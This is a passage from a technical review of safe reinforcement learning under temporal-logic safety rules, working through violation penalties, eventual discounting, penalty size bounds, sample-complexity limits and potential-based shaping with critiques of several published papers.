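The wording of the assumption suggests the strict reading, since it refers to reaching a desired state without violating the safety requirement, but the proof suggests the loose one. The proof uses the assumption to obtain a policy that satisfies the rule with "maximum (non-zero) probability". Hasanbeig and colleagues explicitly define a policy as satisfying a formula if it does so with probability greater than zero. It would also be a little odd to conclude that a policy "maximises" the safety probability if the assumption already guaranteed that the maximum was 1.

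The delay example refutes the theorem only on the loose reading. The strict reading excludes it because no policy in that example is surely safe. The crossing example refutes the theorem on both readings, because staying put is surely safe.

### What can be proved

The theorem becomes true under the strict reading with a constant task reward. More precisely, suppose the task reward is r at every step, the violation penalty r_N is less than r, 0 < γ < 1, and at least one policy has a safety probability of 1. Then the policies with the highest expected return are exactly those with a safety probability of 1.

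To prove it, let T be the number of moves the agent makes before the one that breaks the rule. A violating run earns r on the first T moves and r_N on every later one, so its return is

r/(1 − γ) − γ^T × (r − r_N)/(1 − γ).

A safe run has a return of r/(1 − γ), which fits the same formula if γ^T counts as 0 for runs that never break the rule. Averaging over all the runs of a policy gives

V = r/(1 − γ) − (r − r_N)/(1 − γ) × E[γ^T].

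A surely safe policy has E[γ^T] = 0, so it reaches the highest possible value, r/(1 − γ). A policy that breaks the rule with any positive probability has E[γ^T] above 0, so its value is lower.

The formula also explains the delay example. When no policy is surely safe, the agent minimises E[γ^T], which gives early violations more weight than late ones. E[γ^T] is 0.5 for Gamble and about 0.005 for Delay, so the agent chooses Delay.

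A constant task reward is a severe restriction because it gives the agent no information about the task, but the same idea also covers a more useful case. Suppose that some surely safe policy already has the highest return without the penalty, and that the penalty is lower than every task reward. Adding the penalty lowers the return of every violating run and leaves the return of safe runs unchanged. The safe policy therefore keeps the highest return, and any policy that sometimes breaks the rule falls strictly below it, even if the two were tied before.

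In the bridge example on the grid, the highest-scoring policy is also the safest because one of the shortest routes obeys the rule. Any penalty below −1 is enough to single out that route.

If the workbench is moved from (2, 2) to (2, 10), at the far end of the grid, the shortest safe route takes 20 moves and has a return of about −7.30 at γ = 0.9. With a penalty of −2, an agent that goes up one square and then straight across the lava receives −1, −1, −2 and −2, for a return of about −4.98. The best policy now breaks the rule, even though the penalty is below every task reward, a surely safe policy exists and nothing in the environment is random. The penalty has to be below about −3.5 for the safe route to have the higher return. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that some finite penalty always suffices in the setting it studies, but a designer cannot find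 that penalty from the task rewards alone, which is what Theorem 15 would allow.

### Eventual discounting

The delay example goes wrong because a late violation is penalised less than an early one. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) proposed a way of counting time that removes this difference in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. They designed it for tasks in which the agent must reach certain automaton states again and again. The agent receives a reward of 1 on each visit, and the discount factor applies only at steps spent in those states, so the time between visits does not reduce the reward.

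In the paper's example, action A always leads to a cycle with a visit every second step. Action B leads to a cycle with a visit at every step with probability α, and otherwise the agent fails permanently. Under ordinary discounting, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so B is worth more whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). The paper gives the threshold as 1/2, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, B is worth 6 and A about 5.3, although B fails 40% of the time. Under eventual discounting, both cycles are worth 1/(1 − γ) once the agent is in them, so A has the higher value because it always reaches its cycle.

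*DeepLTL* (2024) uses the same method to train a single agent on many instructions, and illustrates the need for it with an action that fails only one time in a hundred. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention but do not pursue a similar option, a discount factor that is below 1 only where the agent earns a positive reward.

Goodall and Belardinelli apply the idea to safety in RECREG. They set the task reward aside and define a cost, which is 1 whenever the agent moves into a violating state of the product MDP and 0 otherwise. Discounting begins only once the agent is in a violating state. Since it can never leave those states, every violating run has the same total cost,

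1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

whether the violation comes on the first move or the millionth. Every safe run costs 0. The expected cost of a policy is therefore Pr(violation)/(1 − γ), and the policy with the lowest cost is the one with the highest safety probability.

This is the core of their Proposition 1, which covers every starting point at once. For any risk level ε, no other policy has a larger set of product states from which the probability of a violation stays below ε. In the main text, they mistakenly describe the result as maximising the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but the proof minimises it.

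Like the proof of Theorem 15, this proof splits the expected return into safe and violating runs and replaces each average with a constant. Unlike in that proof, both constants are correct here.

With γ = 0.9, the two actions in the delay example now compare as follows.

| Action | Safety probability | Return with ordinary discounting | Cost with eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
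| Delay | 0 | about −0.05 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

Gamble has the lower penalty, so the agent picks the safer action. The value of γ no longer matters, because it multiplies every policy's penalty by the same number. The ranking would be the same if the run ended at the violation, with a single penalty of 1 and no discounting.

Attaching the discounting to violations is essential. Suppose a designer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step that ends in a safe state and discounts only at those steps. Every step is safe until the agent breaks the rule, so until then this is the same as ordinary discounting. Gamble is worth 5 and Delay about 9.95, and the agent chooses Delay. The same distinction matters in Voloshin and colleagues' general error bound, which grows with the number of rewarded visits on runs that end in failure. A run may make many such visits before it fails if safe states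 are rewarded, but if violations are counted instead, the error is zero for a run that never breaks the rule because it has no counted visits.

Eventual discounting does not help in the crossing example. The violation there comes on the first move, so Cross is still worth 8 and Stay 0 if the penalty and the task reward are added together. RECREG avoids this conflict by training one policy for the task and another only for safety. The safety policy takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky.

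There are other ways to penalise all violations equally. Alur and colleagues show that using the long-run average reward works for safety rules. If each step gives a reward of 1 before a violation and 0 afterwards, an infinite run averages 1 if it is safe and 0 if it contains a violation, however late. In runs of fixed length, the designer can instead wait until the last step to give the reward or penalty. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that discounting then does not change the ranking of policies, because it shrinks every final reward or penalty by the same factor. If runs can end early, this no longer holds, and the agent favours policies that succeed sooner. Waiting until the last step also makes the signal very small at low discount factors. After 100 steps at γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 has shrunk to less than 0.00003.

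### The price of ignoring delay

Removing the discount on late violations also has a drawback, which is that an agent bound to break the rule either tomorrow or in fifty years has no incentive to wait, because the penalty is 10 either way.

The problem is worse when every action carries some risk at every step, as it does for most real machines. Suppose one policy breaks the rule with probability one in a million per step, and another with probability one half. Over an infinite run both are certain to break it, so both have a safety probability of 0 and the same penalty under eventual discounting. Ordinary discounting at γ = 0.9 separates them, with E[γ^T] at about 0.00001 for the first policy and 0.91 for the second. It therefore ranks these two policies sensibly, although it gets the ranking wrong in the delay example.

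The two policies differ again if the period is limited. Over 1,000 steps, the careful policy breaks the rule with a probability of about 0.001, while the reckless one almost certainly breaks it. When they check actions, Goodall and Belardinelli similarly assume that if the probability of ever breaking the rule is above the permitted level, so is the probability of breaking it within some fixed number of steps. That number is small in cases like their examples, a car that is already too close to stop and a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen, but it would be about 10,000 for a risk of one in a million per step and a permitted level of 1%.

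Eventual discounting also makes learning harder. Suppose an agent trained by Q-learning stays on a safe square, and its initial estimate of the future cost is 0.5. With ordinary discounting at 0.9, the target of the first update is 0.45, and the estimate falls towards its correct value of 0 with further updates. Eventual discounting applies no discount on a safe square, so the target is the immediate cost of 0 plus the full estimate, which is 0.5 again, and no amount of experience on that square will correct it. Starting all estimates at 0 avoids this when they are stored in a table, but the initial estimates of a neural network are more or less arbitrary.

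Ordinary discounting makes the update a contraction. Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equations have only one solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, makes this point about a related measure of safety, the worst margin along a run. Without discounting, the equation for this measure is not a contraction and gives no direct target for learning. With discounting, it has a unique solution, which approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1.

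A discount factor close to 1 is therefore a possible compromise, but it slows learning. At γ = 0.999, Delay correctly scores below Gamble in the delay example, since 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.95. But the contraction then guarantees only that the largest error will halve within about 700 rounds of updates, compared with seven at γ = 0.9.

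## How large the penalty must be, and what finite data can settle

The penalty cannot be set from the task rewards alone. In a deterministic world, the designer also has to know how long the agent can postpone a violation after making it unavoidable. In a random world, the designer has to know the smallest difference in risk for which the penalty must outweigh the task rewards, and experience may not be enough to determine it.

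### Deterministic worlds

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if the agent has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it, as on the icy slope above the lava. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state.

Suppose the task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent that has broken the rule receives −C at every step for ever. Let H be the largest number of task rewards that the agent can still collect before the first penalty, counting the reward for the unsafe action itself. At best each of them equals r_max, so the return from an unsafe action is at most

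r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − Cγ^H/(1 − γ).

After a safe action the agent can stay safe for ever. At worst it then earns r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to score higher if the first expression is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table shows the threshold for task rewards between 0 and 1. The last column is the sum of the infinite series of penalties, counted from the moment of the violation.

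| γ | H | C must exceed | Total penalty, C/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

Each extra step of delay multiplies the first term of the bound by 1/γ. This has little effect at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.9 a penalty delayed by 50 steps must be nearly 200 times as large as the best task reward before discounting.

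The derivation assumes that the penalties never stop, but on the grid with the distant workbench, the exit ended the run after two. This is why a penalty of −2 was too weak there and the threshold was about −3.5, even though −2 satisfies the bound. Stepping onto the lava brings the penalty at once, so H = 0, and with rewards from −1 to 10 the bound requires only C > 1. A single penalty of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 for touching the lava would have matched the endless series. The unsafe route would then have had a return of about −18.1, well below the safe route's −7.30.

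The published bound also has a small error. Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state, which is correct if the penalty arrives on the same step as the violation, as it does with a safeguard automaton. In their own reward rule the penalty starts one step later, so the exponent should be H + 1. For example, with γ = 0.5, H = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the published bound is C > 1, but with C = 1.5 an unsafe action can still return 0.75 while a safe one returns 0. The correction is negligible in their experiments, where γ = 0.99 and H = 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, it would raise the threshold from about 0.11 to 0.12.

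Their learning program keeps recalculating C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. It cannot measure the true delay, so they tried 5 and 10 for H and kept 10, which worked slightly better.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to know the delay. Their problem is when to switch between an experimental controller for a vehicle and a trusted backup. In a deterministic world with n states, a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state must break the rule in fewer than n moves or not at all, because otherwise it returns to an earlier state and goes round the same loop for ever. If the task rewards are never negative, a penalty of

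r_max / (γ^n(1 − γ))

is therefore large enough. It pushes the return of every violating policy of this kind below zero, while a safe policy always has a return of at least zero. So the sign of the best return also tells the designer whether a safe policy exists.

The formula's drawback is that the penalty can be very large. For the bridge grid, with 400 pairs of square and automaton state, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 2 × 10¹⁹. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum run length, 150 or 400 steps, and used γ = 0.995. With a reward of 1 per step, the penalty is then about 424 or 1,485.

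Their version for random worlds also divides by the smallest probability of any path of n steps. If the least likely outcome of a single move has probability 0.1, that path probability could be as low as 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which would raise the penalty on the grid to about 2 × 10⁴¹⁹. This is too large for a double-precision number, whose maximum is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Miller and colleagues remark in a footnote that an explicit formula helps in choosing the data type for training.

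### Random worlds

A far smaller penalty is enough when every run ends. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent loses K points once, at the moment it breaks the rule. For a given policy, let G be the expected total task reward and p the safety probability. Compare a policy that is as safe as possible with one that is less safe:

V = G − K(1 − p)

V_safest − V_other = (G_safest − G_other) + K(p_safest − p_other)

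V_safest − V_other ≥ −D(R_max − R_min) + K × gap

Here D is an upper limit on the expected length of a run, R_min and R_max are the limits on the task reward per step, and the gap is the smallest non-zero difference in safety probability between the safest policy and any other. The last line is above zero, and the safest policy therefore wins, whenever

K > D(R_max − R_min)/gap.

The second line of the argument depends on a late violation reducing the return as much as an early one, which is true without discounting. The limit D must hold for every policy, so the agent must not be able to walk in circles forever. A time limit ensures this, provided that the state includes the time left. The range from R_min to R_max must also include zero. If every step gives a reward of exactly 1, the formula gives a penalty of zero, although a risky policy that prolongs the run would collect more reward.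 Setting R_min to 0 corrects the bound in that case.

Finally, the gap must be above zero. The comparison needs to cover only deterministic policies, because one of them always has the highest return. A finite product MDP has finitely many of these, which keeps the gap above zero. Including randomised policies would reduce it to zero, because an agent could take the risky action with arbitrarily small probability.

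With runs of ten steps on average and rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.1 requires a penalty of 100, and a gap of one in a million requires a penalty of 10 million. The bound is close to the true threshold in the stay-or-cross example, where a one-off penalty must exceed 90 and the formula gives 100.

The formula is hard to use because the gap depends on the safety probabilities of all the policies. The bridge grid has 4⁴⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and a designer who knew how safe each one was could pick the safest without the formula.

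The same algebra gives a weaker guarantee that does not involve the gap. The policy with the highest return must score at least as well as the safest one, so its safety probability can fall short of the maximum by at most D(R_max − R_min)/K. With D = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 1,000 keeps the agent's safety probability within one percentage point of the maximum. A designer who can say how much extra risk is tolerable can choose K this way. At K = 1,000, the agent will accept a violation probability one percentage point higher in exchange for more than 10 extra points of task reward.

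### The Minmax penalty

Too large a penalty can slow learning, so Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that leads to safe policies whatever the task rewards are. They call it the Minmax penalty. They bound it using two properties of the environment, its "diameter" and its "controllability", which play much the same roles as D and the gap above. The diameter reflects how long the agent may take, and the controllability reflects how much its choice of policy affects the risk.

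The theory first appeared in 2023 as an exact threshold, but that version contained two mistakes. As printed, the controllability is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which happens on almost any grid, for instance when two policies differ only in how they cross a few empty squares. The penalty is then infinite, because the formula divides by the controllability. Counting only the non-zero differences, as the gap does, would fix this.

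The second mistake is the claim in part (ii) of the theorem that every penalty below the threshold is too weak. This is false when the task reward already favours the safe route, as it does on the original bridge grid. A threshold that must work for all possible task rewards can be far higher than a particular task needs.

The 2024 version replaces the exact threshold with a lower and an upper bound, which corrects the second mistake. The first mistake would remain if the bounds still divided by a controllability of zero. The 2024 version also includes a theorem that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The abstract of the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), does not claim an exact threshold and focuses on a practical rule.

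Under this rule, the agent sets the penalty for an unsafe move by subtracting the highest value it has estimated for any state from the lowest. If the highest so far is 10 and the lowest is −4, the penalty is −14. An unsafe move that ends the run is then worse than landing in the worst state the agent knows about. The rule adds no settings to tune, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the rewards.

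The penalty can also increase its own size, because the estimated values include penalties the agent has already received. Suppose every move from a certain square leads straight into lava. As the agent learns this, its estimate for the square falls to −14. That is now the lowest value, so the penalty becomes −24, the estimate falls to −24, and the penalty becomes −34. The penalty keeps growing until the agent stops visiting such squares, which is useful in some ways.

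But the rule doesn't account for small differences in risk. In the stay-or-cross example, the state values run from 0 to 10, so the rule sets the penalty at 10, and the agent still crosses. The penalty would need to be 90 to prevent this, and the example has no hopeless state to raise it towards that level. The rule produced safe policies in simulated control tasks, but it can't guarantee them in a random environment.

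### Risks too small to see

Smaller gaps require larger penalties and are also harder to detect, which is a further problem for an agent that learns from experience.

A policy with a one-in-a-million risk of breaking the rule at each step is certain to break it eventually, but has about a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of completing 10,000 steps without a violation. At ten steps a second, the first violation comes after about 28 hours on average.

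Ten thousand steps without a violation provide fairly little evidence about risks of this size, because they rule out only risks above about 3 in 10,000 per step, with 95% confidence. Ruling out risks above one in a million per step at the same confidence takes about 3 million steps without a violation.

A larger penalty does not help an agent that has never received it. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of a violation, 99 out of 100 training runs of 10,000 steps will contain no violation, and in those runs a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 10 million produce exactly the same experience. In the remaining runs, the larger penalty makes the average penalty per step harder to estimate. A one-off penalty of 10 million averages 10 points per step, but with a standard deviation of about 10,000, so the agent would need about 100 million steps to estimate the average to within a point or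 so.

No learning algorithm can get round this for rules of the form "never do X", at least if the guarantee has to hold in every environment of a given size. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, which requires that after some number of steps N, the algorithm very probably outputs a policy close to the best one. N must be fixed in advance from the size of the environment and the required accuracy and confidence.

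A small example shows why no such N exists. The agent chooses once between two rooms, A and B, and stays in the chosen room forever. In one version of the world, room A has a small risk q of a violation at every step and room B has none. In a second version, the risk is in room B instead. The safety probability is 1 in the safe room and 0 in the other.

Suppose the algorithm runs for N steps, with any number of restarts, in a world where both rooms are harmless. Let a be the probability that it ends up recommending room A. If room A is actually risky, N steps still pass without a violation with probability at least (1 − q)^N, and the algorithm then has no observation that distinguishes this world from the harmless one. It therefore recommends the risky room with probability at least a(1 − q)^N. If room B is the risky one, that probability is at least (1 − a)(1 − q)^N. Since either a or 1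 − a is at least 1/2, one of these bounds is at least half of (1 − q)^N. For any N, a small enough q brings (1 − q)^N above 0.99, so the algorithm is wrong at least 49% of the time in one of the two risky worlds.

The argument makes no assumption about how the algorithm works, so it applies to penalties of any size, to eventual discounting and to methods that first learn a model of the environment. The automaton doesn't help, because the difficulty comes entirely from the environment.

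A PAC guarantee is possible only for temporal logic rules that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "Never touch lava in the first 1,000 steps" is one such rule. Without the step limit it no longer qualifies, because no finite run can confirm that the agent never touches lava. Liveness properties such as "eventually reach the exit" do not qualify either.

A fixed horizon helps because risks too small to detect in the data have little time to cause a violation. Over 1,000 steps, a risk of q per step leads to a violation with probability at most 1,000q. If the designer can accept a 1% chance of a violation, risks below one in 100,000 per step can be ignored, and about 300,000 steps without a violation are enough to rule out larger ones with 95% confidence.

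Ordinary discounting has a similar effect. Agents can learn to maximise a discounted return from finite data because rewards far in the future hardly count, but for the same reason they largely ignore late violations.

### How much data a guarantee takes

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the impossibility result by assuming that any risk above the permitted level shows up within a fixed number of steps, H*. This assumption fails in the two-room example, because for any H* there is a q too small to show up within H* steps.

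They suggest raising H* until the agent is safe enough, or setting it to the longest distance in the automaton from its starting state to a violation. The second suggestion suits the Seaquest rule about surfacing within 30 steps, because its automaton counts the steps. It works badly for the bridge rule. That automaton can go from "no wood" to "violated" in one or two transitions, but it contains no information about the ice, and an agent on an icy slope may slide for ten steps before it reaches the lava.

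Given the horizon H*, the version of RECREG that learns a model counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the proportions as estimated probabilities. If, for every state and action, the estimated probability of any set of next states is off by at most ε′/H*, the errors add up to at most ε′ over H* steps. In that case, RECREG can safely allow any action whose estimated risk is at most ε_t − ε′, where ε_t is the permitted risk.

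The number of visits this takes follows from a standard inequality on estimated probabilities. With |S| environment states and |A| actions, the required accuracy holds everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ if the agent has tried every action in every state at least

(2H*²/ε′²) × ln(|S||A|(2^|S| − 2)/δ)

times. For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, H* = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 157 million visits for each of the 400 combinations of square and action, or 63 billion moves in all.

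The size of the automaton does not appear in the formula. The program already has the automaton's transition table, so it has to learn only how the environment behaves, and a rule with 31 automaton states needs no more visits than one with two unless it also needs a longer horizon. The horizon makes the bound large. With H* at 10,000, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million risk, the bound rises to 157 trillion visits per combination.

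Safety over a whole run also requires more visits, because the risks permitted at each step must add up to no more than the total. Sharing a total of 2% equally over 100 moves leaves 0.02% for each. If half of that is the allowance for estimation error, ε′ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the number of visits rises by a factor of 10,000. Goodall and Belardinelli describe an equal split as usually too conservative, and in practice they also use a budget that shrinks at each step only by the risk the agent has actually taken.

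By contrast, raising the confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00025 adds only about 7% to the number of visits. But on an endless run, the theorem allows the same probability of failure at every step, and these probabilities add up without limit, so it guarantees nothing about the run as a whole unless δ shrinks over time.

These are worst-case figures, which a designer can reduce. If each move on the grid can lead to only five squares, and the program knows which, the number of visits falls from 157 million to about 25 million. The constant in the formula is also about four times larger than necessary, because Goodall and Belardinelli define the distance between two distributions as half the distance used in the inequality they rely on. Correcting the constant lowers the number to about 6 million visits per combination.

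Even with a smaller constant, the theorem still requires the agent to try every action in every state, including the actions that step onto lava. The agent could do this without breaking the bridge rule once it had built the bridge, but under "never touch lava" it would have to break the rule millions of times to obtain the guarantee.

Thomas and colleagues' method does not require the agent to visit every state. Their learned model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and the agent judges the action by the worst state in the set. Suppose the set always contains the true next state, and C is large enough that even the best return from an unsafe action is below r_min/(1 − γ). Then, if some action has a worst-case return of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's preferred action is safe. Where the agent has little data, the sets have to be large, and every action may fail this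 test.

Finite data again cannot settle whether the sets contain the true next state when outcomes are very rare. Thomas and colleagues also found that judging by the worst case made the agent too cautious and harmed its exploration, so in their experiments they averaged over the predictions of several models instead. The theorem does not cover an agent that learns from these averages.

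## Graded signals that warn before a violation

An agent that trains with a violation penalty gets no safety signal until it breaks the rule. Under the diver rule in Seaquest, the penalty arrives only when the 30-step countdown runs out. Q-learning then propagates the penalty back one step at a time, so the first violation lowers only the value estimate for the last move, and the agent must revisit the same states before the estimate for the previous move changes. Discounting also weakens the penalty's effect on moves made many steps earlier.

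Quint and colleagues point out that a rare penalty that is large compared with the task reward can make the agent needlessly cautious early in training, so that it stops exploring. They propose a graded signal instead, in which the agent receives a small penalty when the automaton moves closer to a violation and gets it back when the automaton moves away.

### Two meanings of "shaping"

Researchers use "shaping" for both violation penalties and graded signals of this kind, although the two have different purposes. Designers add a violation penalty to change which policy is best, for example so that the short route across the lava no longer scores highest. Potential-based shaping should leave the best policy unchanged and only help the agent find it sooner, so it cannot make up for a violation penalty that is too small.

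To use it, the designer gives every automaton state q a number Φ(q), called its potential. Here a higher potential means more danger. When the automaton moves from q to q′, the agent's cost goes up by

γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

If the agent learns from rewards instead of costs, the program subtracts this amount from the reward.

Suppose an automaton has a "clear" state with potential 0 and a "near danger" state with potential 0.25, and γ = 0.9. Approaching the danger adds a penalty of 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.225. Retreating on the next move adds a penalty of 0.9 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is a reward of 0.25. Because this reward comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and exactly cancels the first penalty. The total is also zero if the agent waits near the danger before it retreats, because each step of waiting adds a reward of 0.025.

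The same thing happens on every run. Each potential along the way enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T moves only the two ends are left:

Σ γ^t (γΦ(q_{t+1}) − Φ(q_t)) = γ^T Φ(q_T) − Φ(q₀), where t runs from 0 to T − 1.

On an endless run, the first term approaches zero. The total is then −Φ(q₀) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

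If an agent keeps its cost estimates in a table, starting them at 0 and adding the shaping term leads to the same choices, given the same experience, as starting them at Φ(q) without the shaping term. The potential is in effect a first guess at the future cost, which the agent has to unlearn if it is wrong.

### What can break the cancellation

Most training runs end, so the term γ^T Φ(q_T) does not vanish. Suppose the exit lies beside the lava and the agent reaches it on its third move, with the automaton in "near danger". The leftover penalty is 0.729 × 0.25, or about 0.18. An equally good exit in a clear area would leave no penalty. The agent therefore loses reward for finishing near the lava, although it has kept the rule and can no longer break it. To prevent this, the program should count the potential as 0 whenever a run ends, so that the last step cancels any remaining penalty.

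The 2023 conference paper *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, by Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, uses a potential that measures how far the agent still is from completing its task, and states that the best policy is unaffected. But the runs have a time limit, and the potential is 0 only if the agent has succeeded. As the formula stands, a failed run loses reward equal to the remaining distance, which can change which policy is best.

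Suppose success gives a reward of 10. One policy succeeds half the time and ends 10 squares from the goal when it fails. Another succeeds 40% of the time and ends 1 square away when it fails. If we leave out the constant for the starting position, the first policy scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 and the second scores 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so the second scores higher under the shaped reward even though it fails more often. Setting the final potential to 0 changes the scores to 5 and 4, which correctly ranks the first policy higher.

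The shaping term must also use the same discounting as the return. RECREG's safety policy uses eventual discounting, which applies no discount before a violation, but Goodall and Belardinelli write the shaping term with an ordinary γ. Taken literally, with γ = 0.9, this term gives the agent a penalty of 0.225 for approaching danger and a reward of 0.25 for retreating. Each round trip gains the agent 0.025, so 400 of them would offset the penalty of 10 for a violation. Replacing γ with 1 before a violation removes this gain. But the leftover term then no longer shrinks with time, so an endless run that settles in "near danger" is penalised 0.25 more than one that settles in "clear", even if both are safe.

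### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, but only a well-chosen one speeds up learning. The simplest potential depends on the number of transitions from an automaton state to the nearest violating state. This gives a useful countdown under the diver rule but no warning under "never touch lava", because that automaton has only one safe state. Under the bridge rule, "no wood" and "wood" are both one transition from "violated", so the potential changes when the agent builds the bridge but not when it walks towards the lava.

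A designer can work around this by adding states. In the simulated robot tasks of Safety Gym, Quint and colleagues divide the robot's hazard sensor readings into ten levels and feed the current level to the automaton. The automaton state then records how close the nearest hazard is, so the potential can rise before a collision.

Goodall and Belardinelli try two potentials computed from the automaton alone. The "automated" version, which they take from work on reward machines, runs value iteration (a standard way to calculate each state's value) on the automaton, with a separate discount factor γ′ below γ. If entering a violating state has a cost of 1 and γ′ = 0.9, a state one transition away gets a potential of 1 and a state ten transitions away gets about 0.39. The calculation assumes that the agent heads straight for a violation, so it gives a very pessimistic estimate of future cost.

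Goodall and Belardinelli's "cycle-based" version counts the transitions needed to return to the automaton's starting state. Under the diver rule, surfacing resets the automaton from any point in the countdown, so every countdown state would have a potential of 1. The agent would be penalised once for picking up a diver and receive an offsetting reward on surfacing. This suits rules that reset, but the bridge rule has no way back from "wood" to "no wood", so the method would give "wood" and "bridge" the same infinite potential as "violated". Goodall and Belardinelli assign violating states an infinite potential, which a working program has to replace with a large finite number.

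None of these potentials accounts for the environment. An automaton state may be one transition from a violation that the agent is very unlikely to cause, or many transitions from a violation it can hardly avoid. Adalat and Belardinelli make a similar objection to automated shaping, and say the problem limits the method to simple monitors.

Quint and colleagues instead learn the potential from experience. They record how many steps usually pass between a visit to an automaton state and the next violation, and set

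Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps to a violation / baseline).

The baseline is the length of a run divided by the number of violations the designer will tolerate. A Safety Gym run lasts 1,000 steps and the limit in the experiments is 25 violations, so the baseline is 40 steps.

| Expected steps to a violation | Potential |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.001 |

Moving from a state that is typically 80 steps from a violation to one that is typically 20 steps away therefore adds a penalty of 0.99 × 0.71 − 0.25, or about 0.45, at γ = 0.99. Another setting, β, scales all these penalties. The program updates the potentials only between runs, so they stay fixed during the cancellation.

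The expected time depends on the agent's current policy as well as the environment, so as the agent gets better at avoiding hazards, the potentials fall and the warnings weaken. For a rule that the agent must never break, the baseline formula would divide by zero. As the limit approaches zero, the baseline grows without bound, every potential approaches 1 and the warning disappears. A designer would have to pick the baseline for such a rule by hand, although Quint and colleagues found that its exact value made little difference.

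In their experiments, the learned cost gave a better return for the same number of violations only when the penalty weight was small. At those weights, agents earned high returns but often broke the rule.

### Measuring distance in the environment

Balakrishnan and colleagues make the potential depend directly on the environment's state. They use symbolic automata, whose transitions depend on conditions such as "x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4" instead of labels, so a program can compute how far the agent is from meeting the next condition. The potential is that distance plus a low estimate of the distance remaining afterwards, minimised over the transitions that make progress. An agent at (0, 0) that must reach x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4 has a Manhattan distance of 8 left, and every step in the right direction lowers that distance, even while the automaton stays in the same state.

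They compared this with a plain reward for success and with potentials that count only automaton transitions, taken from a 2020 paper by Lavaei and colleagues. The agent moved on grids where one move in ten slipped sideways.

On a 6 by 6 grid with a single target, counting transitions worked no better than the plain reward, because the count does not change until the agent reaches the target. On a 25 by 25 grid with three regions to visit in order, agents using either reward learned nothing useful in 50,000 training rounds, while agents using the distance-based potential began to succeed fairly quickly.

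Counting transitions made results worse on a third map. The agent could visit A, B and then D, or C and then D. The second route had fewer transitions, but walls made it far harder to follow. Agents trained on the transition count rarely succeeded, while those trained on the plain reward, which treats both routes alike, did much better. The theorem guarantees that the best policies stay the same, but not that the agent will find one quickly.

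These were tasks to complete rather than hazards to avoid. For a safety rule, the equivalent potential would rise as the agent gets physically closer to the lava. Computing it requires a map or a distance sensor, whereas the basic safety automaton needs only a contact detector.

### RECREG's test on the Colour Bomb grid

Goodall and Belardinelli tested shaping with a 22-state automaton for a safety rule in Colour Bomb Gridworld V2. They tried both kinds of potential on the version of RECREG that learns without a model of the environment, and on Q-learning with a fixed weight λ on violations. The Q-learning method is closer to the safeguard's penalty.

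The same rule was hard to satisfy in the main experiments, where the target was a safety probability of 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning had an average return of 32.7 and a safety probability of 0. Q-learning with the violation penalty had a return of 22.7 and a safety probability of 0.949, and RECREG had 22.0 and 0.978. These are averages over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs.

Goodall and Belardinelli report the shaping results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

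| Potential | RECREG | Q-learning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Slightly unstable, settled on a worse policy | Collapsed to the safest policy, with no task reward |
| Cycle-based | More stable, reached the best policy | Improved both safety and return |

Both algorithms learned more slowly without counterfactual experiences, a method that uses one move to update every automaton state. RECREG also had a low safety probability without them.

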